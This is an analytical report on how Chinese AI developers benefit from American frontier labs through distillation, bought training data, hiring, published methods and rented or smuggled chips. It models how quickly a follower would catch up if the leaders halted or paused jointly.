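The strongest reaction came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any models other than its own. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as reasoning that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that the motive was to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven notes that ByteDance had banned the distillation of closed models as early as 2023, so the new rule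 may be less of a change than was reported.

The ban is evidence of what Zhang believes, or wants Washington to think he believes, but not of whether he is right. He acknowledged that doing without distillation was making ByteDance fall behind, which the company can withstand because it has other sources of income. Smaller Chinese laboratories that depend on their next model release would find it much harder to make the same choice.

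## What else passes from leader to follower?

ByteDance has banned distilling other companies' models, but it can still learn from the American leaders in ways they can't stop by closing suspicious accounts. It buys from Silicon Valley firms that make training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which summarises a Forbes investigation. It can also hire people who have worked elsewhere. Its researchers can read the leaders' papers, build on other developers' open-weight models and see from each new American model which ideas are worth pursuing.

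### Knowing that a result is possible

Rivals learn from a new model that its results are possible, even when its developer explains nothing. They can then put their researchers and chips into reproducing those results instead of spreading both over ideas that may fail. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister after he ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954.

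ChatGPT persuaded DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. When OpenAI launched it in 2022, DeepSeek was looking for something important to work on, and its ideas included nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. An unnamed source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

Epoch AI describes a better-documented case from biology. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed its results at the end of 2020 but didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. That same day, about seven months after the results, a small team of academics published their own program, RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2.

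The academics knew in outline how AlphaFold 2 worked. A single neural network predicted a protein's shape directly from the sequences of related proteins. It used attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh different parts of a text, and its last part handled a shape the same way however the shape was rotated. They did not know the detailed design, the quantity DeepMind trained the network to minimise, or its training tricks.

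RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match the real ones, according to figures Epoch read off a graph. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch estimates at 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of what AlphaFold 2 used. The ten-point gap may reflect the smaller training run, the details DeepMind held back, or both. Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient program overall.

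An outline and the knowledge that the method worked were therefore enough to get the academics most of the way in seven months. But they could afford to retrain their program if something went wrong. A frontier language model costs far more to train, so a follower gets fewer attempts. On the other hand, the big AI companies have many more researchers than a university team. Epoch has heard a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. Even if this is true, Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, five months after o1-preview.

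### Published methods

A published paper can give rivals the details the academics lacked, such as the exact design and the settings that work. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, spread this way after Google researchers published it in 2017, and developers now widely build on it.

It is hard to measure how much faster a field moves when everybody can see the best solution. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tries to measure this using 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries in total. The contests posed NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, so people keep looking for better approximate ones. In the earlier contests everyone could see every entry, but the organisers later hid all entries for the first two days.

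Yin and Wang counted records, meaning entries that beat all earlier ones. They compared the hidden phase with the same period in fully open contests and with the open phase that followed in the same contest. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden ones.

Their explanation is that a contestant can set a record either by trying a new approach, which rarely works, or by improving one part of the best existing entry. When that entry is hidden, only its owner can improve it.

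Yin and Wang tested this on closed data-science competitions by comparing the current record holder with everyone else. After n attempts, the record holder's chance of setting another record was roughly proportional to 1/ln n, and everyone else's to 1/n. Between the 100th and 10,000th attempts, the record holder's chance therefore falls by about half, and everyone else's by a factor of about 100.

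They suggest that AI laboratories follow the same pattern, with leaders that keep their methods private pulling further ahead. The 2.3 figure shouldn't carry over, though. It counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. A contestant can also copy a rival's code and submit a better version the same day, whereas a laboratory that reads a rival's paper still has to train a model. Some of the burst after day two may have come from contestants combining two days of other people's ideas at once. And record holders may keep setting records partly because they are better programmers.

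The direction of the effect is more believable, because it follows from how people build on each other's work. But if closed American laboratories had shut followers out as thoroughly as the contests shut out other contestants, the lag should have grown steadily. Instead, it has stayed at about four to eight months since early 2025, with no clear trend. Followers must still be learning a lot about the leaders' work, or using their own research to make up for what they can't see.

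### Open weights, and methods that flow back

An open-weight model passes on more than any paper does, because the pretraining is already done. Many developers download the weights and go straight to fine-tuning. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, traced 770 models on a public leaderboard back to only 211 base models.

Very little passes from the leaders to the followers through open weights, because the leaders keep their best models closed. Open weights now mostly help followers learn from one another, and increasingly help American companies learn from China. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia says Western laboratories also use Chinese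 models as teachers. Its example is the American company Thinking Machines, which did so although it pretrained its model Inkling itself.

Chinese methods flow back too. When a language model writes, it stores data on every earlier word fragment, and in long texts this data can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the data so that the same chip can handle more text. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on this kind of efficiency. A researcher at an American frontier laboratory told the student newspaper Stanford Review that many of the exciting new papers on training models with human feedback came from China.

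Researchers at Stanford whom the paper's writers knew agreed, and several raised the subject themselves. These are only impressions, though, and ChinaTalk judges that American innovations still far outnumber Chinese ones. Because ideas pass both ways, the exchange narrows the gap less than it seems to. Epoch AI points out that if a published trick doubles what every developer gets out of a chip, a developer with ten times as many chips is still ten times ahead. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps whoever is behind.

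### Researchers who change employer

Researchers know things that never get into a paper, such as which experiments failed and what makes a large training run go wrong. Economists call this tacit knowledge. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites evidence of "learning by hiring", in which a company gains technical know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers. It adds that restrictions on changing jobs affect how much of this know-how companies can absorb. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) expects the effect to be strong in AI, because people learn the skills by working where the technology is most advanced. This research concerns companies' productivity and performance, and doesn't estimate how many months a hire takes off a leader's lead.

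Researchers move in both directions between leaders and followers. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, but the leaders can usually pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore probably does more to help the American leaders overtake one another than to help Chinese followers. Many of the leaders are also in or near San Francisco, where, ChinaTalk notes, ideas can spread through house parties.

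Meta made the biggest attempt to catch up by hiring in 2025, when it recruited heavily from its rivals for its Superintelligence Labs. In September 2026 its best model was in the group just behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Moonshot's and DeepSeek's. Meta also has far more chips than either company, so its position doesn't show how much the hiring helped.

### Second-hand data and practice environments

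Developers can buy *practice environments* for reinforcement learning. Each is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and a way to score the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI and found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and that an accurate copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000.

A task with faulty grading wastes the computing power spent training on it as well as its purchase price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training. At that rate, a run with 10,000 tasks uses $24 million of computing power, and if half the tasks have faulty grading, $12 million is wasted.

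Followers can avoid some waste by buying products the leaders have already tried. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says that Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI for this reason. An American laboratory can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but the vendor's staff still remember what went wrong when they build something similar for another customer. One vendor, Surge AI, advertises environments built by the same experts who work for the frontier laboratories.

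Waiting also makes the products cheaper, because a vendor can resell a finished environment at almost no cost and its value falls as models improve. Older tasks may also suit a follower better, since a task that has become too easy for the leader could be about right for a model six months behind. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

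Six Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to industry sources quoted by Forbes. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this figure covers all kinds of data labelling and that there is no separate estimate for practice environments. Some vendors depend on Chinese customers much more than others. ChinaTalk reports that China provided 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but about half of AfterQuery's.

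Nathan Lambert plays down the importance of bought data. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry's offerings were relatively poor, that building data and environments in-house was often better, and that large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labelling teams. But companies can do both, and ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

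Data can also leak. On 30 March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen four terabytes from Mercor. The data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. It isn't clear how much of it was training data.

### When the leaders publish less

Leaders can stop publishing papers whenever they like, and OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1. Rivals then have to work from an outline, as the AlphaFold imitators did, and pay for more of their own experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still need trial and error, whatever they learn from the leaders. Epoch AI finds that both use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

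The market in data is harder to close, since the vendors are separate companies. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing substantially more of this work in-house, and one reason to do so is to keep training priorities secret. Politicians may also restrict the vendors' sales. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US could stop sales to China under existing law. Congressman Michael McCaul has warned vendors to stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*.

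Staff will keep changing jobs, and others learn that a result is possible as soon as a company releases or demonstrates a model. A leader could keep that knowledge from rivals only by hiding the model altogether.

Closing one channel may also push followers towards another. According to the newsletter Interconnected, China has no full data industry of its own, and some Chinese laboratories distil because they are short of data. Those with enough data need to distil much less. If Washington stopped the data sales, some developers would presumably distil more, and if distillation became harder, they would have more reason to buy data. Cutting off one channel would therefore slow followers by less than that channel now speeds them up.

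### Can anyone separate the channels?

Economists have measured how much companies in other industries gain from one another's research. Epoch AI cites a finding that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. This figure is hard to convert into months of AI progress.

Mertens and colleagues come closest to a measurement for language models. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

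ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, c is the computing power used to train it, and β is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in computing power. δ is the advantage of a later release, ν is the advantage of coming from a particular developer, and ε is whatever is left over. β was 0.789, and δ was 0.692 for models from the last nine months of the data. Dividing δ by β gives 0.877, and 10 to that power is about 7.5, so a model from the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much computing power to match a similar model from the last nine months.

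That 7.5 is the progress that developers shared. It includes published methods, hiring and resold data, but also anything several developers worked out independently. Distillation has no separate term. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's own technique, ν, but any benefit most developers got from it would end up in δ. They also left out reasoning models, so the data provide little evidence about practice environments.

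The study is more informative about the combined size of these channels. From Llama 2 70B, the best early model, to GPT-4.5, extra computing power added 2.9 to the left-hand side of the equation, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. The computing figures for closed models are outside estimates, but computing power still dominated when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. They conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

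Another approach is to see which stage of training improved a model most. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 gained mainly from reinforcement learning, where practice environments matter, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from fine-tuning on examples, where distillation happens. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese laboratories may distil more. Two models are weak evidence, though, and gains from fine-tuning need not come from a rival, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

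## How far behind would followers be on their own?

Nobody has managed to separate the channels of diffusion by comparing finished models, but analysts can also start with chips. They can estimate how far behind the followers should be using the leaders' lead in chips and how much those extra chips add to capability. The followers are closer than that, and the difference roughly measures what they gain from the leaders, plus anything else that makes up for a shortage of chips.

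### From chips to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made this calculation for China. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the finding that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves Chinese models about 6.5 months behind, close to the measured lag.

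The conversion from chips to months is

lead = m × log₂(R)

where R is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's, and m is the number of months that each doubling is worth. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings, so a lead of 13 months makes each doubling worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation are then worth two doublings, or four times the chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the effect. A Chinese laboratory that distils does about as well as one with four times as many chips that doesn't.

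ChinaTalk suspects that diffusion as a whole saves followers somewhat more than 6.5 months, because they also buy last year's training data cheaply and hear about new methods. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without diffusion. This estimate excludes the two months that ChinaTalk adds elsewhere for unreleased American models, which would bring the figure closer to 16.

### What the arithmetic assumes

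If a doubling of computing power equals 3.25 months of progress, the leaders' effective computing power doubles about 3.7 times a year, a 13-fold increase. Laboratories don't buy 13 times as many chips every year, so the conversion presumably counts better methods as well as more hardware. It also assumes that both sides have the same methods today. On that reading, a Chinese developer using current methods on a sixteenth of the chips would get a model as good as the best American model of 13 months ago.

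A follower that could learn nothing from the leader would have to find those methods itself, which is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments and other work, some of which a follower can skip if it already knows what succeeded. If a follower's own methods got half as much out of each chip, it would be another 3.25 months behind. The 13-month estimate is therefore for the lag without distillation, and it is too low for a follower that relied only on its own research.

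Under other assumptions, the lead could be shorter than 13 months. Laboratories use many of their chips to answer customers' requests, and American laboratories have far more customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. If American laboratories use a larger share of their chips for customers, their advantage in research chips would be below 16 to 1. At 8 to 1, the lead would be about 10 months. The same advantage in chips would also give a shorter lead if the leaders improved faster, because they would get through each doubling in less time.

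Even if the 13 months are right, followers wouldn't fall that far behind as soon as they lost access to the leaders' work, because their models would keep what they had already learned. Their progress would slow by an amount that depends on the *diffusion share*, the fraction of a follower's current progress that comes from diffusion. IFP's figures don't determine the share, because distillation can close half the gap without supplying half the progress. If the share were a half, a follower cut off from all diffusion would make half a month of progress for every month the leaders made, and would take about 13 months to go from 6.5 months behind to 13.

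### Is distillation really worth half the gap?

Saif Khan, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is nearly the same proportion as in IFP's estimate. The article puts Chinese models three to six months behind, so on their own they could be just under 6 to 12 months behind. This is less than IFP's 13 months because the article starts from a shorter lag. Khan's estimate is only weak confirmation of IFP's, since his centre is an offshoot of IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, and the two estimates may come from the same work.

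IFP based its distillation figure on little evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments training small models on R1's answers. Those results may not carry over to frontier models.

Some specialists think the effect is much smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post, accepts that a frontier model's answers are a cheap and very good way to start a new model off on reasoning, but argues that Chinese progress wouldn't stop or slow substantially without them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the Chinese companies in Anthropic's February disclosure had used Claude for, and judged the impact very mixed. Both could be wrong about the total effect, because the companies may have used American models in ways that Anthropic didn't detect.

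If distillation is worth only two months, Chinese developers would still be about 6.5 months behind with a sixteenth of the chips, so something else would have to make up the other 4.5 months. Other kinds of diffusion could explain it, chips could matter less than IFP thinks, or Chinese laboratories could make better use of theirs. The explanation matters a lot for a slowdown, because when the leader stops, a follower runs out of things to borrow but keeps its own efficiency.

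### Does scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Many people credit China's progress to a chip shortage that forced its engineers to be more efficient, and some evidence supports this. DeepSeek is known for getting a lot out of few chips, and the US Congress's House Select Committee on the CCP (Chinese Communist Party) reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have all prioritized compute-efficient models. But for efficiency to explain the whole 6.5 months, Chinese laboratories would have to get four times as much out of each chip as American ones.

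ChinaTalk reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to find better methods faster than labs with many. Testing ideas takes chips, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the same argument.

Followers can also look more efficient than they are. A follower that uses the leader's discoveries spends less to reach the same result, but only because the leader already paid for the failed experiments.

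American laboratories can adopt the efficiency methods that Chinese developers publish, which also weakens the scarcity explanation. A fourfold advantage would have to come from methods that the Americans haven't copied. Some of China's progress probably comes from efficiency, but a lasting fourfold advantage is hard to believe.

### Where the followers' chips come from

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022. He puts the United States at more than 30 million and Chinese-designed chips in China at about one million. The chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia add almost another million. He warns that all such estimates are rough, but his give a ratio of about 15 to 1, close to IFP's. Losing the rented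 chips would halve China's total and, at 3.25 months per doubling, add about three months to the lag.

American chips also get into China itself. In January 2026 the US approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect its own chip industry. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million graphics cards this year, mostly a type for gaming and design that falls just under the export limits. Chips are also smuggled in. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. In another case, involving $2.5 billion, prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others.

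Renting is the biggest channel through which Chinese developers use chips that the US bars from sale to China. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on barred chips in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

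US officials say that the strongest recent Chinese models depended on banned or smuggled chips. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Officials have also said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't name the training chips, although its paper on V3 did. That omission is consistent with the accusation but is only weak evidence for it.

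Chinese chips can't easily replace Nvidia's. Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Training also needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Huawei's newest connection between chips carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's, though the gap is shrinking. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei chips, which can handle the easier job of answering customers, leaving its Nvidia chips free for training.

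Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the House committee that limited capital, as well as export controls, holds back Chinese developers, particularly start-ups. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without export controls, a start-up would still struggle to afford as many chips as the leaders have.

### The tightening of late 2026

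In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. This suggests that Chinese companies had been renting much of that capacity and haven't yet regained access. On 16 November Washington announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, The Straits Times reported.

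The reported delays to Z.ai's releases are the first sign that the new rules are slowing a leading Chinese developer, but they are weak evidence because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. The evidence that enforcement can reduce supply is better. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

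A single cut in supply, such as the loss of the rented chips, adds a fixed number of months to the lag. The lag keeps growing only if the follower's supply grows more slowly than the leader's year after year. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the ratio for chips in use also halved, the lag would grow by 3.25 months in that year.

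That trend could reverse in the longer run. Each year, China has been importing about 90 immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. *The Lithography Lever* discusses an estimate that, if these imports continue, China could approach or reach parity with the US in making AI chips within a decade. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of these machines. The AI Futures Project expects America to win, but agrees in *Why America Wins* that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't begin rapidly improving itself until the 2030s.

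### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that if America and its allies acted against both the chip routes and distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asked the US for more money to stop smuggling, limits on the use of foreign data centres, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access to chips in January, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not.

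Anthropic would profit from these measures, which would hold back rivals that give their models away or sell access to them cheaply. Chips that don't go to China go mostly to American customers, and Amazon, one of the biggest suppliers of computing power, says it can't meet demand this year or next. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues for selling China more chips, and his company would profit from that.

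Anthropic also has a safety argument for a larger lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him and reports that none of the people he asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough.

IFP's conversion offers a way to test the 12 to 24 months. The table uses 3.25 months per doubling throughout and leaves out distillation.

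| Situation | Ratio of computing power | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Study cited by Anthropic, after tighter US restrictions | 11 | 11 |
| IFP, counting chips that China rents | 16 | 13 |
| Zakaria's count, without the rented chips | 30 | 16 |
| Yearly chip output of each country, from 80,000 Hours | 50 | 18 |
| Ratio needed for a 24-month lead | 167 | 24 |

Ending distillation would put the leaders about 13 months ahead, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. The study that Anthropic cites gives a lead slightly below that range. Chinese developers would be about 18 months behind if they had only Chinese-made chips, but it would take years to reach that point because the American chips already in China will keep working. The House committee claims that China couldn't field a competitive AI industry at all without Western supplies and stolen capabilities. An 18-month lag would be a serious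 handicap, but far less severe than what the committee describes.

A 24-month lead requires a ratio of 167 to 1 in chips in use. IFP's estimates of 2026 output, which Feith quotes, are 6.89 million chips for the US and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, counted in units of Nvidia's B300, or between about 43 and 110 to 1. If the chips in use were in the same proportion, the lead would be 18 to 22 months. Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to compound as leaders run more experiments and AI systems do more of the research. The table leaves out this effect, and without it even the highest ratio from IFP's figures gives a lead of less than 24 months.

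There is also little time for the lag to grow, since it can grow by at most one month per month, and that only if the follower makes no progress. The leaders would make a little over 31 months of progress between May 2026 and the end of 2028. If Chinese developers were 6.5 months behind in May 2026, then to be 24 months behind by the end of 2028 they would have to make only about 14 months of progress, less than half the leaders' speed. To be 12 months behind, they would need to slow only to about four fifths of the leaders' speed. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI still put the best Chinese models six to seven months behind, although the tighter rules on rented chips and the newest defences against distillation had barely begun to take effect.

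## If the leader stopped, how long until it was caught?

In Gan's model, if the American leaders stopped, a follower six months behind would take more than six months to catch up, because diffusion weakens as the gap narrows.

The leader here has to be all the leading American companies together, since another would soon pass any one of them that stopped alone.

### A follower that slows down as it gets closer

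Gan gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

A convenient unit of capability is one month of progress at the leader's speed before it stopped. In these units, a follower that has stayed six months behind has a gap of 6 and a speed of 1, the same as the leader's before it stopped. If four fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a is 0.2 and δG is 0.8, so δ is 0.8 divided by 6, or about 13% a month.

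On the day the leader stops, the gap is still 6 and the follower still moves at full speed. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 0.4 and its speed is 0.6. Just before it draws level, it has almost nothing left to borrow and moves at 0.2, the speed of its own research. After t months the gap is

G(t) = (G + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens after

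catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example it is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The lag before the halt was the gap divided by the follower's speed, G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by that lag leaves a formula that contains only u:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With u = 4, the ratio is 5 × 1.609 / 4, or about 2, so this follower takes about twice its lag to catch up. As u approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so a follower that borrows nothing takes exactly its lag.

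The table applies these formulas to a six-month lag, so its figures are calculated rather than measured. "Lead left" is the remaining gap, in months of progress at the leader's old speed.

| Diffusion share | u | Catch-up time (months) | Lead left after a 3-month halt | Lead left after a 6-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

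All the catch-up times are proportional to the lag. A follower with an 80% diffusion share would need 8 months to close a 4-month lag and 16 months to close an 8-month lag.

### A short halt still costs most of its length

A short pause would use up more of the lead than the bottom row might suggest. If the follower needs a year to erase a six-month lead, a three-month halt leaves 3.5 months of it, not the 4.5 that a steady pace would leave. The follower closes most of the gap early, while it still has plenty to copy, and slows down towards the end.

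The diffusion share therefore matters much less for a short halt than for a long one. Diffusion doubles the time until the follower draws level, but over the first three months the lead falls by 3.0 months with no diffusion and by 2.5 months with an 80% share. This half-month difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of the lag.

Public trackers would probably not show the leader's advantage shrinking during a halt. They measure lag back from today, so the months of the halt add to it. Three months into the halt, the follower with the 80% share would have reached the level the leader had 3.5 months before stopping, or 6.5 months before today. The measured lag would have risen from 6 months to 6.5, although the leader had lost more than a third of its advantage. During a halt, the capability gap in points is a better measure of that advantage.

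If the leader restarts at its old speed after three months, the gap widens again because the follower, now closer, has less to copy and moves more slowly than the leader. By the same formulas, a year after the restart the lead is back up to 5.5 months if the diffusion share is 80% and 5.0 months if it is 50%. With no diffusion, it stays at 3.0 months permanently.

If this is right, a leader that halts briefly later regains much of the lead it loses. But the recovery depends entirely on the assumption that diffusion is proportional to the gap. The lag grew again after DeepSeek R1 nearly closed it in January 2025, which fits the assumption, but the leaders' larger supply of chips would explain it just as well. A leader that needs its lead at a particular moment, such as when it releases a dangerous capability, also can't count on having a year to rebuild it.

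### Gan's calibration

In the simple formulas, the follower's own research speed is constant, but in Gan's full model it grows. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles research speed, so a laboratory that devotes a constant share of its chips to research does research twice as fast each year. Better models speed up research further.

In Gan's scenario, the leader stops at the start of the scale, when AI can first automate the engineering side of machine learning. Members of the AI Futures Project put their median dates for that milestone between 2027 and 2030, so Gan's figures apply to a later halt rather than one this winter.

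Gan sets the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12 months, then solves for the remaining parameters. In the resulting fit, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress when the leader stops. He then varies the follower to see how much the catch-up time depends on it. In the table, "own research" is the follower's research speed without any help, as a fraction of the speed the leader would have at the same capability and date. The last two columns are for a joint pause.

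| Diffusion share | Own research | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of a joint pause | After 24 months of a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0%, with the leader's computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The simple formula gives catch-up times close to those in the first column, such as 9.3 months for the 61% share and 7.7 months for the 41% share. Growth in computing power therefore makes little difference to how long a follower needs to catch up if it starts at once.

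The follower in the fourth row borrows nothing and has half the leader's computing power, which is what the leader had six months earlier. It repeats the leader's progress at the leader's old pace, so it catches up in six months. The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader has now, so it catches up in 4.4 months.

### Why a joint pause shortens the time

In a joint pause, both sides stop improving their models, so the gap doesn't change, but both keep installing chips. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, it starts the same distance behind but with much more computing power. Its own research would run twice as fast after a one-year pause and four times as fast after a two-year pause.

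In the simple formula, doubling a from 0.2 to 0.4 in the 80% example cuts the catch-up time from 12.1 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.2. Gan's full model gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. More chips don't speed up diffusion in his model, so they shorten catch-up time by the smallest percentage for the follower with the highest diffusion share.

This matters most for agreements meant to last. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. By Gan's account, they pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart five years later. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme, they would find it in time at the beginning of Gan's pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, but not a year into the pause, when it needs only 8.6 months.

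Gan adds payoffs and monitoring costs for the two countries and finds that an agreement would be worth keeping for both until month 18.9. He chose those payoffs for illustration, so the date means little by itself. The fall in catch-up time is more reliable, because it barely changes when he assumes that crossing the scale at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18. After two years of pause, catch-up then takes 5.8 months instead of 5.7.

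This depends on both sides continuing to buy chips at the same rate. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change how much companies invest. Laboratories that couldn't train better models might buy fewer chips, or just as many to serve customers. If purchases fell, the catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

### Being overtaken and losing the race

Gan also considers a case where the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing. The follower passes the leader's paused level after about a year, but the leader restarts and still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6.

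There are two reasons. First, once the follower catches up, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Second, the leader's chips have doubled six times by then, so its research restarts eight times as fast as when it stopped. It then takes under four months to cross a scale that would otherwise have taken it 18.

A leader that halts for longer than the catch-up time therefore loses first place but does not necessarily lose the race, at least against a follower this dependent on diffusion. A follower that did most of its own research would keep going at nearly full speed after it drew level. Even temporary first place may be valuable. Gan's agreement game assumes it is, for example because a country could use its advantage before either side reached the end of the scale.

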